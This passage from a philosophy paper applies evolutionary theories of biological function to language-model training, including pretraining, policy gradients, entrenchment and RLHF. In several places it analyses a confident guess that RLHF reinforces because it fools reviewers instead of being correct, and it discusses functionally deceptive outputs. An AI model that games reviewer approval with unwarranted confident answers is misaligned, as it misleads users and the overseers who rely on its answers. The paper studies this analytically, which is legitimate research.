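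Griffiths also has to accept that the function would lapse very slowly. If the group moved to a coast with plenty of iodine, tasting would soon stop protecting anyone, but on his account protecting the thyroid could still be its function 200,000 years later. He might not mind, since he already accepts that eyes keep their function longer in a small cave population than in a large one. But this notion of function would give little help to a biologist who wanted to know whether tasting was still useful.

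### Old selection plus recent use

Schwartz thinks that modern-history theories run together two things that can come apart, a trait's being useful and selection's favouring it for that use. His continuing-usefulness theory requires both but lets them happen at different times. A trait X has the proper function F at time t if and only if:

1. at some time before t, natural selection produced, modified or maintained X because X's doing F contributed to the fitness of individuals with X; and
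2. X's doing F has recently and importantly contributed to the survival and reproduction of organisms of this species that have X.

Schwartz repeats the proposal in *The Continuing Usefulness Account of Proper Function* (2002). Some philosophers had asked what it could mean for a trait to contribute to fitness when no rival trait does worse. He answers that a contribution is just a causal role. Feathers help a bird survive by letting it fly, and we can work out how they do this without comparing the bird with others.

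The theory easily handles the tasters, because selection once favoured tasting for protecting the thyroid, and tasting still protects it. It also handles vestiges. The ancestors of naked mole rats could see with their eyes, but the eyes have not enabled sight recently, so seeing is not their function. Like Godfrey-Smith, Schwartz leaves "recently" undefined and expects most cases to be clear.

He still has to know that selection favoured a trait at some time. For feathers, he can point to how well their structure suits flight. They are very strong for their weight, and microscopic hooks join their parts into a surface that generates lift. This is a fair answer to Amundson and Lauder for traits that are elaborately suited to their use.

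Schwartz's theory is less help where a trait acquires a new use without changing. Human tooth-baring began as a preparation for biting and now expresses anger. Suppose that everyone has bared their teeth in the same way ever since it began to express anger. The movement no longer serves biting, the use for which selection favoured it, and without variants selection has never favoured it for signalling. Schwartz's theory therefore gives it neither function, so missing variation is still a problem when old traits gain new uses. Griffiths does better here, because he can ask whether ordinary variation would have led to selection for signalling.

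Under Schwartz's conditions, a trait can also regain its function when it becomes useful again after a long gap. If a flood carried cave fish with working eyes back into sunlit water, the eyes would regain the function of seeing as soon as they had helped some of the fish survive, even without new selection.

### Doing without rivals

Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, drops the requirement of selection over rivals entirely. On his weak theory, an organism's trait has the function of producing an effect if and only if the trait is hereditary and past instances of it contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors by producing that effect, and so helped cause the trait to be reproduced in that lineage. The strong theory, his name for the standard view, adds that there must have been selection for the trait because it produced that effect.

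Buller argues that the strong theory already depends on the idea of contribution that he uses. Polar bears with warm coats also have heavy coats, so both groups have the same average fitness. To say that selection favoured the coats for their warmth and not their weight, we first have to know that warmth is what helped the bears. The strong theory also has trouble with the parts of a complex organ. If competing versions of an organ all share a component that the organ can't work without, there has been selection for the organ but none for the component, even though the component surely has a function.

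One worry is that functions without selection no longer explain why traits exist. Buller thinks selection explains less than people suppose. It changes how common a trait is in a population, but an individual zebra has a heart because its ancestors' hearts kept them alive long enough to have offspring that inherited hearts. Neander disagrees because complex traits evolve in steps, and selection makes each step far more likely by spreading the previous one through the population. Buller replies that this makes the complex trait more likely to appear somewhere in the population, not in any particular individual. His reply is debatable, but judging by the tasters, he doesn't need it. If tasting kept the group from dying out, it helps explain why the group has tasters now, whether or not it ever had non-tasters.

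Buller also has to show that the theory doesn't give every useful trait a function. A flying fish would die if it stayed in the air, and its weight brings it back to the water. Buller denies that having weight therefore has a function, because no mutation could produce a weightless fish, and so having weight is not hereditary in his sense. A specific weight, such as 7.6 pounds, can vary and can have a function, for instance if it affects how long the fish glides. To have a function, then, a trait must be able to vary, but it need not have varied.

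The weak theory does not say how recently a trait must have contributed to fitness. The eyes of the mole rat's distant ancestors contributed to fitness by seeing, and that contribution helped to reproduce eyes in the lineage, so the definition as written still gives today's mole rat eyes the function of seeing. Buller notes that most etiological theorists mean the recent past, and he could require that the contribution be recent. The result would resemble Schwartz's theory without its selection condition. The two theories would differ on a trait that spread by chance and later became useful without facing any rivals, which would have a function only under Buller's revised theory.

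### Present contribution and the first time a trait helps

Other philosophers define functions by what a trait contributes now. For Christopher Boorse, a trait's physiological function is its typical contribution to survival and reproduction among members of the species of the same sex and similar age. Kraemer defends a theory of this kind. Schwartz had worried that such a theory would count too many effects as functions, since a zebra's eye also carries blood from an artery to a vein and may help to keep out parasites. Kraemer accepts these as functions if they are typical ways in which eyes help zebras. An eye that sees well but makes too little of the enzyme that kills bacteria is working in one respect and failing in another. He excludes freak benefits, as when a squirrel's tail catches in a crevice and stops the squirrel from running under a car. He adds that physiologists and neuroscientists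 constantly describe functions and rarely mention evolution. This seems right about physiology, but it leaves open why the trait is there, which etiological theories were meant to explain.

Present-contribution theories also need some history. Neander objected that if a disease stopped an organ from working in everyone, failure would become typical and the disease would no longer count as a disease. Boorse responded by measuring what is typical over a period that might include millennia. Garson observes in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* that this makes the theory historical. He makes the same point about Bigelow and Pargetter's propensity theory, which refers to a creature's natural habitat. If the Arctic ice melted quickly, the polar bear's natural habitat would still be the ice for a time, presumably because polar bears recently thrived there. These theorists therefore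 also have to decide how much of the past to count.

The theories differ most clearly over a trait that helps for the first time. Suppose a mutation makes one flour beetle resistant to a pesticide. Bigelow and Pargetter give the mutation a function as soon as it starts to help, because it already tends to improve survival in the beetles' natural habitat. On Boorse's definition, it should not have a function yet, because what happens in one beetle is not typical of the species. Garson nevertheless lists Boorse among those who feel that a beneficial new trait has a function from the start. Garson himself calls the first benefit a lucky accident. On modern-history theories and Schwartz's theory, too, the trait has no function yet, because selection has not favoured it.

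Buller also agrees, and gives the clearest reason. In his example, females mate with several males, and a mutation gives one male sperm that kill other males' sperm, so he fathers many more offspring. The killer sperm have no function in him, because he has them only by a chance mutation, but they do have a function in his sons, who have them because the sperm helped their father reproduce. Schwartz could say the same about the sons, since their father outcompeted ordinary males, which amounts to one generation of selection. I think it is right to say the function starts with the sons if functions are supposed to explain why traits exist. Millikan similarly treats useful by-products, and traits co-opted for new uses, as having only causal-role functions.

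Brunet, Doolittle and Bielawski (2021), in *The role of purifying selection*, object to any definition of function based on contribution to fitness alone. They criticize a proposal by Brzović and Šustar about the human genome, after a large research project had claimed that 80.4% of the genome consisted of functional elements. Brzović and Šustar did not require past selection for a trait, only that it contribute to the fitness of the organism and its ancestors. Brunet and colleagues restate this proposal in terms of purifying selection, which amounts to maintenance selection. In their version, a trait has a function if purifying selection maintains it for some effect now and has done so for some time, whatever explains its origin. This differs slightly from Buller's theory because it requires variants, a requirement Buller had removed.

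One of their complaints, that a creationist could accept such a definition, seems minor, since even a creationist can be right that eyes are for seeing. Their stronger complaint is about complexity that arises by accident. Suppose two proteins, A and B, happen to stick together and stabilise each other. Mutations that would have made either protein unstable on its own are now harmless, so they accumulate by chance. Eventually the cell can't lose B without harm, because A has come to depend on it. Purifying selection now maintains B, although the cell might be no worse off if it had never had either protein. Brunet and colleagues suspect that much of the spliceosome, the elaborate machinery that edits RNA copies of genes, arose this way.

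They would rather call B's stabilising of A an effect than a function. But their objection also applies to modern-history theories, which hold that recent selection maintaining a trait is enough to give it a function, whatever the trait's origin. If variants without B have recently died out because A became unstable, Godfrey-Smith and Griffiths must say that B's function is to stabilise A. I don't find that absurd. B is still there because it stabilises A, although it would be a mistake to infer that B ever improved the cell.

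An antiviral protein in Old World monkeys and apes breaks down RNA better than its ancestor did because of two changes, at positions 64 and 132. Brunet and colleagues report that either change alone made the ancestral protein worse at this, by 46% for the change at 64 and 21% for the change at 132. The first change must therefore have spread by chance, at least with respect to fighting viruses, and become useful only when the second arrived. Bigelow and Pargetter would give it an antiviral function from that moment, while Buller would do so only from the next generation, which inherited both changes because they had helped.

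The table applies the theories to four cases. Tooth-baring is an example of a trait whose use has changed, and the killer sperm belong to the first male to have them.

| Case and proposed function | Godfrey-Smith | Griffiths | Schwartz | Buller | Present contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vestige: mole rats' eyes, for seeing | No | No | No | Yes, unless the contribution must be recent | No, though Boorse's long time span could delay this |
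| No variation: tasting in the uniform population, for protecting the thyroid | Only if "recent" covers thousands of years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changed use: human tooth-baring, for expressing anger | Yes, if selection recently kept it for that | Yes, if ordinary variation would have led to such selection | Yes, if selection ever favoured it for that | Yes | Yes |
| Newly useful: killer sperm, for killing rivals' sperm | No | No | No | No, but yes in the sons | Yes for Bigelow and Pargetter, not until typical on Boorse's definition |

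## What counts as selection, copying and recency in training

Philosophers wrote these definitions for animals, which reproduce. A language model has one set of weights that training keeps adjusting, and its answers leave no offspring. Before we can ask which phase of training gave the confident guess its function, we need to know what in training corresponds to the trait, its rivals, copying and success, and how much training counts as recent. Some of these are easy to identify, but others depend on details of the algorithm, which can affect whether an answer is under selection at all.

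### Traits, rivals and success

The trait is an output type, such as the confident guess. The competing traits are the other answers the model might give to the same question. Asked when the bridge engineer was born, the model might give a precise year, hedge with "probably around 1850", or admit that it doesn't know. The probability of each answer corresponds to a trait's share of the population.

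Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, describe this correspondence for a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The learner picks each response with a probability proportional to its weight. If the response succeeds, its weight grows in proportion to the success. Suppose that "1847" and "I don't know" both start with a weight of 1, and that only "1847" earns a point. After the learner first picks "1847", the weights are 2 and 1, and the chance of picking it again has risen from a half to two-thirds. If we treat the weights as numbers of individuals and the points as fitness, one type is outbreeding another in a population. Developers don't train language models in quite this way, but the analogy shows how to translate Godfrey-Smith's definition.

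| In the definition | In a zebra | In training |
|---|---|---|
| The item | This zebra's heart | This answer, "1847" |
| Its family | The hearts it belongs with | Confident guesses |
| The system it is part of | The zebra | The network, or the output type itself |
| The copied property | The arrangement of muscle and valves | A precise date in a tone without doubt |
| Success | More surviving offspring | A higher probability after an update |
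| The function | Pumping blood | Whatever effect earned the higher probability |

The third row is the hardest to apply to training, because Godfrey-Smith requires that the trait add to the fitness of the system that contains it. A guess that scores well only makes similar guesses more probable; it does not help the network survive or multiply. The closest biological parallel is the mouse gene that gets into more than its share of sex cells without benefiting the mouse. Griffiths allows the gene itself to be the system, and applying the requirement to training depends on the same allowance.

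### Learning without offspring

Godfrey-Smith also requires copying, and it is debatable whether answers copy one another. Many etiological theorists accept that an animal's behaviour can acquire functions through trial and error. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson describes an animal that tries running, jumping and pulling a lever, gets a food pellet for pulling the lever, and so pulls it more often. Millikan thinks later lever-pulls are copies of earlier ones. Garson suspects it is more accurate to say the animal has retained one disposition at the expense of others.

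Reinforcement learning in a language model can be described either as copying or as preserving a disposition. When a confident guess scores well, the algorithm changes the weights to make answers like it more probable. Later guesses then sound confident partly because an earlier one did, which is close to copying. But the same weights persist throughout, so we could also say that training has preserved their disposition to guess.

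On Garson's generalised theory it doesn't matter which description we choose, because a trait's function is any activity that caused the trait to be copied more than its rivals in a population, or simply to last longer than they did. He argues that natural selection creates functions because it explains why a trait exists, separates functions from lucky accidents and leaves room for malfunction. Retention can do all of this too, so anyone who accepts functions from natural selection has no good reason to insist on copying.

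Garson's main example is the selection of synapses, the connections between neurons. If a kitten has one eye covered from birth, most neurons in part of its visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye. Disuse alone can't explain this, because a kitten blinded in both eyes keeps neurons that respond to both. The synapses serving the open eye must therefore be driving out the others. Synapses have no offspring, but those that win this competition remain because they carry visual information to the rest of the brain, which Garson takes to be their function. He thinks that Hebb's rule alone, by which neurons that fire together strengthen their connection, creates no new functions, because the connections don't compete. Pretraining can look like Hebb's rule for words, so we need to know whether a model's possible outputs compete.

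Williams applies Nicholas Shea's account of function, which does not depend on competition, to language models. On this account, an outcome is a function of a behaviour if producing that outcome has systematically stabilised the disposition to produce it. Natural selection can do this, as can contributing to an organism's own survival or learning from feedback. A frog snaps at small black flying things, but the habit was stabilised because they were usually flies, so the snap fails if the frog catches something small and black that isn't nutritious. The learning can happen within one individual's life, so a function can be as recent as the last few lessons, but one lucky reward with no systematic cause is not enough to create a function.

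Shea distinguishes between learning from feedback and copying what others do, and pretraining has something of both. The model receives a penalty that depends on its own probabilities, which is feedback, but the penalty measures only how well those probabilities match what somebody wrote. Williams counts this as stabilisation, which seems right, although the penalty does not respond to any effect on a reader.

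Another option is to keep the copying requirement and appeal, as Garson's critic Brandon Conley does, to Millikan's distinction between direct and derived proper functions. A new synapse has no direct function because it is not a copy, but it can derive a function from the brain mechanism that made it, which evolved to adapt animals to their surroundings. Similarly, a model's answers could derive their functions from the training procedure. If developers keep using RLHF because it makes models helpful, then a guess that impresses reviewers by fooling them has the derived function of being helpful, even though it fails to perform that function.

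Garson accepts derived functions but finds this route needlessly complicated. The route also has a problem with misleading outputs, because a derived function reflects only what a training procedure is for, which can differ from what it actually reinforces. Perhaps the guess has both a derived function and a conflicting one that comes from reinforcement. Garson allows such conflicts. For example, the brain's reward system may have evolved to pursue food and sex and then acquired, through learning, the function of pursuing cocaine.

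### Whether answers compete

Without a copying requirement, too many things might have functions. Soft rocks on a beach wear away and hard ones remain, but nobody thinks that a rock's hardness is for resisting erosion. Garson first replied that functions arise only in populations, whose members affect one another's chances, whereas the erosion of one rock doesn't affect the others. Critics then proposed cases in which rocks do affect one another. Neander imagined rocks piled up so that the waves grind them together, and others imagined rocks crashing down a mountain or turning in a rock tumbler, where every rock can strike many others.

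Peter Schulte suggested that the rocks lack competition. When two hungry mice run for the same pellet, the same act benefits the faster one and harms the slower, whereas a hard rock gains nothing by wearing down a soft one. Garson adopted a version of this idea in 2024. He now defines a population as a collection of individuals of the same type whose use of common resources affects one another's ability to use them, and thereby one another's prospects. He counts cooperation over a resource as well as competition.

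A language model's possible answers seem to meet this condition, because the model has a fixed number of occasions on which to answer. These occasions are a limited resource, like the pellet, and each answer uses one up. If the model receives 1,000 questions about obscure engineers and gives 100 more guesses than it used to, it must give 100 fewer answers of other kinds. The fact that the answers' probabilities sum to one, so that none can rise unless another falls, proves little by itself, because proportions always sum to one. As soft rocks disappear, the hard rocks' share of the beach rises towards 100%, although there are no more hard rocks than before.

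The case is slightly weaker for pretraining, where the model only assigns probabilities and does not have to give an answer. But the probabilities must sum to 1, so any probability the model gives to other continuations is unavailable for the one that actually comes next. This makes pretraining more competitive than Hebb's rule.

Answers to different questions do not compete with each other, but the same weights produce them. An update that makes the model answer more confidently about engineers may therefore also make it answer more confidently about minor painters, even if no reviewer ever saw a question about a painter. The confident tone about painters would then be a by-product, unless we count all confident guesses about obscure people as one type of output. This broader type is reasonable if training could not easily have changed one habit without the other.

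Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, thinks the population requirement is a mistake. Biologists use several notions of a population, some of which don't require members to interact. Richard Lewontin, for example, regarded it as natural selection when two strains of bacteria grow at different rates in a test tube without affecting each other. Bourrat would accept that the rocks have functions but call them uninteresting. He finds selection more interesting when things can multiply, because a useful variant spreads and new variants then arise among its many descendants. Repeating this can eventually produce an eye, which selection among rocks that merely survive can't do.

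Training is cumulative in much the same way, even if answers don't literally multiply, because each update starts from the weights that the previous one left. Once a model regularly gives a date for an obscure person, training can also reward it for adding a plausible birthplace, even though the model may hardly ever have given the two together before. So the example of the rocks is not a good reason to deny that a model's answers have functions, whether or not we accept Garson's population requirement.

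### Changes that are not random

Mutations arise without regard to what would be useful, whereas a training algorithm changes weights in a direction calculated to reduce the penalty. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider this difference because some theories of mental representation require a history of selection. They argue that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the penalty during training. They say it doesn't matter that the changes are not random, because natural selection and training both create a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

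Their conclusion seems right, but there is a better argument for it, at least for reinforcement learning. A change in the weights changes how probable each answer is, so it is comparable to a change in a trait's share of the population. Natural selection does not change those shares at random either. The counterpart of mutation is the variation between the answers a model samples. The model draws them at random from its own probabilities before a reviewer or program scores them, so the variation is blind in the relevant way.

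Pretraining does not require the model to try out continuations. The text supplies the continuation to favour, and the algorithm lowers the probability of every alternative, including ones the model has never written. This is less like choosing among existing variants than like working towards a specified target. A continuation can still persist because it matches the text, which is the kind of past effect that an etiological explanation needs. But without trials, no other effect of the continuation can influence whether it persists.

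### The push during pretraining

The network gives each possible output i a score z, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Raising an output's logit raises its probability and lowers the probability of every other output. For simplicity, the formulas below treat each whole answer as a single output whose logit training can move independently. In a real network, many logits depend on the same weights, so the formulas describe how training pushes an output but not exactly where it ends up.

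In pretraining, if the text continues with output y, the penalty is −log p_y. Following the gradient means changing each logit in proportion to how much the change would reduce the penalty. The resulting push is 1 − p on the logit of the output that occurred, and −p on the logit of any output that did not, where p is that output's own probability. If output i follows in a fraction q_i of such texts, the average push on its logit is

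q_i(1 − p_i) + (1 − q_i)(−p_i) = q_i − p_i.

The average push that training gives a continuation is its frequency in the data minus the probability the model gives it. Suppose that "was born in" is followed by a year in 90% of short biographies and by a place in the rest, and that the model gives the year a probability of 70%. The average push on the year is then 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so its probability rises.

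Once the model also gives the year 90%, the average push is zero, but selection continues because individual texts still push. Each text with a year pushes the year's logit up by 0.1, and each text with a place pushes it down by 0.9. These pushes cancel only because texts with a year are nine times as common. If a run of unusual texts or a change elsewhere in the network moves the probability to 95%, the average push becomes −0.05, which moves the probability back toward 90%.

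Bourrat gives a biological example of selection without overall change. A population has two small animals and one tall one. The small animals leave one small offspring between them, and the tall one leaves two, one tall and one small. The next generation therefore has the same makeup. Selection favoured tallness, but imperfect inheritance undid its effect. Similarly, maintenance selection continues after a model reaches a perfect fit in pretraining, because training still lowers the probability of any continuation that the model has come to make too probable.

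The corrections become very small if every text continues in the same way. The model's probability for that continuation and its frequency in the data both approach 1, which leaves almost nothing to correct. Most texts could continue in more than one way, though, so pretraining keeps correcting the model for as long as it runs.

### The push during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning aims to increase the average reward. If r_i is the average reward for output i, and r̄ is the model's average reward over all its outputs, then

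r̄ = Σ_i p_i r_i.

To find the push on a logit, we need to know how raising it changes the probabilities. Raising z_i increases p_i at a rate of p_i(1 − p_i) and reduces every other probability p_j at a rate of p_i p_j. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

push on z_i = p_i(r_i − r̄).

Under the exact policy gradient for a softmax, an output's logit rises if its reward is above the model's current average and falls if its reward is below it. Unlike in pretraining, this change is multiplied by the output's own probability, so even a very well rewarded answer is barely reinforced if the model hardly ever gives it.

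The formula looks very like the replicator equation, the standard description of natural selection among types that breed true:

rate of change of p_i = p_i(r_i − r̄).

Here p_i is a type's share of the population and r_i is its fitness. The equation describes the Hawks and Doves, for instance, if their payoffs depend on the current mix. But the policy gradient applies this quantity to the logit, not to the probability. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out both the resemblance and the difference, and adds that natural gradient ascent gives the replicator equation exactly. A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, not by how far it moves the logits.

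*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives the same result and extends the method to logits that a neural network computes. In steps of size η, the update is

new p_i = old p_i × exp(η r_i) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities sum to one. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives this form too, and notes that it is known elsewhere as the multiplicative weights update. In biological terms, each type leaves exp(η r_i) offspring per head, and the environment then cuts the population back to its old size.

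How quickly a rare answer can replace a common one depends partly on whether the algorithm uses the natural or the ordinary gradient. Suppose a model admits ignorance with a probability of 1% and guesses the other 99% of the time, the admission earns one point more than the guess, and η is 0.1. With the natural gradient, the odds in favour of the admission grow by about 10.5% at each update, and its probability reaches 99% after 92 updates. With the ordinary gradient and the same step size, this takes about 1,080 updates, most of them while the probability is close to 0 or 1. Both methods favour the better-rewarded answer, so both involve selection, but only the natural gradient matches the textbook equation.

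### Answers that have become entrenched

If two answers' rewards differ by one point, the push on the better one is p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of giving it. The push is 0.25 at a probability of 50%, about 0.01 at 99%, and about 0.0001 at 99.99%. As the better answer becomes more likely, the model's average reward approaches that answer's reward, so the answer's advantage over the average shrinks. An answer with a probability of 100% would no longer be under selection, however high its reward.

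Strictly speaking, no answer becomes fully entrenched. The softmax gives every output a probability above zero, and *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* shows that the average reward never reaches the best available value in finite time. With exact gradients, some selection therefore always remains. But developers of language models can't score every possible answer, so they estimate the gradient from the answers the model samples.

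*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) gives the usual estimate. If the model samples an answer and receives reward R, the push is (R − b)(1 − p) on that answer and −(R − b)p on each of the others. In each case, p is again the probability of the answer being pushed. Developers can set the baseline b to zero or to an estimate of the average reward.

Suppose that the guess has a probability of 99% and earns 1 point, that admitting ignorance earns 0, and that b is the average reward, 0.99. When the model guesses, the guess's logit rises by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. When it admits ignorance, the guess's logit rises by 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98. Weighted by frequency, 99% of the average increase in the guess's logit comes from the 1% of cases in which the model admits ignorance. Maintenance selection in animals depends on occasional worse variants in much the same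 way.

*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) shows more generally how the size of an update depends on the probability of the sampled answer and on how concentrated the model's probabilities are. Li describes this as a form of self-regulation, in which a confident model makes smaller updates. In the two-answer case, if R − b were the same size either way, an update after the rare answer would be 99 times as large as one after the common answer. Entrenchment therefore makes most updates tiny but still allows a large correction if the rare answer is sampled.

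A rival answer may never be sampled. If the guess has a probability of 99.99%, a run that samples 10,000 answers to such questions has about a 37% chance of containing only guesses. If the baseline is the average score of several answers to the same question, and they are all guesses with the same score, then R − b is zero every time and the guess is not reinforced. This case parallels the feathers and taste genes that Schwartz and Kraemer used against modern-history theories, because the guess is still rewarded but there are no rivals for selection to act on.

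The baseline can also make Shea's and Garson's accounts disagree. If b is zero, every guess that earns a point raises its own logit slightly, even when the model never tries an alternative. On Shea's account, this could stabilise the guess and so help give it a function, because the reward strengthened the disposition. Garson could reply that this is more like Hebb's rule, since the guess did not do better than any alternative the model tried. The average update is the same with either baseline, so the disagreement is about what happened in a particular run. Garson's answer seems better if the function is supposed to explain why the model guesses rather than admits ignorance. If admitting ignorance would also have earned a point, the guess became more likely only because the model never tried the admission.

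### How much training counts as recent

Griffiths measures recency by how long a useless trait would take to decay. The corresponding measure for a model is the significant period of training, which is the amount of training after which we would expect a type of output that training did not reinforce to have decayed.

"Earned nothing" should mean that the answer loses whatever reward it earned by having the effect in question, while its rivals keep theirs. If the answer and all its rivals earned zero, r_i would equal r̄ and the average push would be zero, so the answer might persist indefinitely apart from the side effects of other updates. Useless eyes dwindle partly because they use energy, but an answer has no such disadvantage. To find the significant period for a guess that impresses reviewers, for example, we ask how quickly guesses would have become rare if impressing reviewers had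 earned them nothing and other answers had still earned points for being useful.

As an invented example, suppose that such a guess would lose 0.1% of its remaining probability at each update. After t updates, the fraction left would be

(1 − 0.001)^t.

About 37% would be left after 1,000 updates, and 10% after about 2,300. If we count an output type as decayed when its probability has fallen to a tenth of its former value, its significant period is about 2,300 updates. The threshold is a choice, like the amount of decay in Griffiths' definition. A threshold of a half would give a period of about 690 updates, and a hundredth would give about 4,600.

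The period varies by output type, even in the same model. The calculation assumes that every update includes questions on which the model might guess. If only one update in a hundred includes them, and the others don't affect the habit, the period is about 230,000 updates. If post-training lasts 20,000 updates, the recent history of a common habit could fall entirely within it, while that of a rare habit would extend back into pretraining.

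Entrenchment also lengthens the period. Suppose a guess now earns nothing, an admission of ignorance earns one point, and the step size is again 0.1. With the ordinary gradient, a guess that starts at 99% probability takes about 540 updates to fall to 50%, while one that starts at 99.99% takes about 50,000. With the natural gradient, the figures are 46 and 92. These are averages for exact updates. With sampled answers, the delay also depends on when the first admission appears. Small groups of animals with few mutations had very long significant periods for the same reason.

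Godfrey-Smith and Griffiths therefore still disagree about a guess that had no rivals during RLHF. But if the guess was entrenched, Griffiths can't attribute the absence of rivals to chance, because the model was extremely unlikely to produce them. He has to consider a longer period, which may include the training that entrenched the guess.

Recency must be measured in updates rather than days, because only updates change how probable an answer is. The same 2,300 updates might take an afternoon on fast computers and a week on slower ones, with the same effect on the model. If a developer then releases the model with fixed weights, it may answer millions of questions over the next year without any of its habits becoming more or less probable. That year adds nothing to the selection history of its answers unless the developer uses people's reactions to them in further training. Biologists measure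 evolutionary time in generations for a similar reason, since a decade contains far more generations of bacteria than of elephants.

Even updates are only a rough unit for comparing periods of training. Developers often change the step size during training, and an update with a tenth of the step size moves the logits about a tenth as far. An update based on 1,000 sampled answers is more likely to include a rare rival answer than one based on ten. Comparing a stretch of pretraining with a stretch of RLHF therefore requires knowing how many updates there were, how large the steps were, and how often the relevant questions came up.

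## Whether fine-tuning gives outputs functions that pretraining did not

Pretraining, instruction tuning and RLHF each make some outputs more probable at the expense of others, so any of them could give outputs functions. Philosophers disagree about whether the later phases, usually called fine-tuning, add functions of a new kind. Several argue that fine-tuning can give answers the function of being true, which pretraining alone generally cannot. Others reply that fine-tuning is too minor a part of training to make such a difference, or that a suitable pretraining corpus would have produced the same model.

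### Feedback on what an answer means

Williams argues that fine-tuning gives outputs a new function because its feedback responds to something different from what pretraining feedback responds to. In his example, Poland quietly moves its capital to Kraków. The model's answer "Warsaw" still correctly predicts what people write, but it is now the wrong answer to the question. We can't tell which standard applies by examining the network, because the same network gives the same answer either way.

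Williams therefore looks at how training stabilised the habit of answering "Warsaw". If the model has had only pretraining, "Warsaw" is still a success, because the habit persisted by matching what people write. If RLHF reviewers also favoured "Warsaw" over other cities because it was the capital, the answer is now a failure, even if the reviewers haven't heard about the move.

Reviewers can also reward a falsehood that they don't notice, so selection for meaning is not always selection for truth. How far the two come apart depends on how often reviewers know the answer or check it. Suppose that the model guesses the bridge engineer's year of birth correctly 5% of the time. Reviewers look up the date in one comparison out of five, and then prefer the guess to "I don't know" only if it is right. When they don't look it up, they prefer the guess 80% of the time. The guess then wins

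0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.65

of all comparisons. Of those 65 percentage points, only one comes from reviewers finding that the guess was right. For the capital of Poland, which most reviewers know, nearly all of a correct answer's success would come from being right. The same phase of training could therefore give answers about capitals the function of being true, and give guesses about obscure engineers a different function.

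The choice of standard also affects how researchers should interpret experiments. Williams discusses a study in which Chen and colleagues trained separate networks, called probes, to read a city's latitude and longitude from the internal activity of two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. When they pushed that activity away from the city's correct position, the model became worse at completing sentences about which country the city was in. Chen and colleagues scored the completions against real geography. Williams thinks they should have used the completions' probability in human writing instead, because the models had only been pretrained.

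Real geography and the patterns in what people write usually agree, but people may well mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. Williams proposes altering a model's internal activity to match either one and seeing which alteration helps the model more. Helping would mean producing more probable text for a model with only pretraining, but more accurate answers for a model with RLHF. The same experiment could therefore support different conclusions about the two models.

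### Functions that involve the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) ask how a model that learns only from text can have internal states about anything outside text. They set two conditions: the state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The first condition is fairly easy to meet, because people who live in the world wrote the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a summary of the paper that humans also learn about quarks and ancient cities through long chains of testimony.

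Their simplest argument that models meet the second condition appeals to fine-tuning. When developers train a model to give more accurate answers, its success depends on what the world is like. Internal states that help it answer correctly then persist because of the information they carry. Like Williams's argument, this one works best where the people or programs scoring the answers can recognise accuracy.

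Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining alone is sometimes enough to establish a function. The first version of their paper (2023) cites Othello-GPT, a model that learned only from written records of moves in the board game Othello. The model developed internal states that track the board and help it predict legal moves. It seems reasonable to say that these states have the function of tracking the board, even though no reviewer ever rewarded the model for getting the board right.

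It doesn't follow that the model's outputs have the function of being legal moves. Suppose 2% of the recorded games that reach a certain position continue with the same illegal move, because players made a mistake or someone recorded the move wrongly. Pretraining will then bring the probability of that move towards 2%. If a program instead gave points only for legal moves, training would bring that probability towards zero. Pretraining can select an internal state for tracking the board while selecting outputs for matching the records, including their errors.

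The 2023 version also suggested that a prompt could give a model a new function, for instance by including examples of a task that requires accurate answers. This is harder to accept on a modern-history theory. A prompt changes which answers are probable without changing the weights, and the success of earlier answers to that prompt does not explain why the model produces its answer. If such answers have a function, they must get it from the training that made the model follow prompts.

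Butlin and Viebahn (2025) make a similar distinction between pretraining and fine-tuning in *AI assertion*. They argue that anything capable of assertion must meet two requirements. Its outputs must have descriptive functions, roughly the function of saying how things are, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. Models with only pretraining fail the first requirement. Fine-tuning for "groundedness" or "correctness" may let a model meet it, but such models still fail the second.

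If they are right, a language model can't lie in any sense that requires assertion. Its answers could still be functionally deceptive, just as a *Photuris* firefly's flashes are deceptive even though nobody can hold her to account for them. Their argument also allows that some fine-tuning, such as training a model to sound friendlier, would not give its answers the descriptive function of saying how things are.

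Instruction tuning is a less clear case, because it rewards the model for matching an example whether or not the example is true. But the developer may have chosen the examples because they were accurate, in which case their accuracy helps explain why the model now gives similar answers.

### Use and optimisation

Grzankowski and colleagues compare fine-tuning to the history of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children started playing with it, the manufacturer began to sell it as a toy and improve it as one by adding colours and making moulds. It is now a toy, and not just a wallpaper cleaner that people play with. The makers of WD-40, by contrast, developed it to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it to lubricate things and remove rust, but there is little evidence that the company has changed the basic product to make it better at either, so Grzankowski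 and colleagues conclude that it is still just a water displacer.

On this view, people can use a pretrained model to answer questions without giving it that function. It acquires the function when developers optimise it for that task, as they do in fine-tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion about SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. They deny that the robot's body gives the model any new connection to the world, because the developers did not train the model on whether the robot's actions succeeded.

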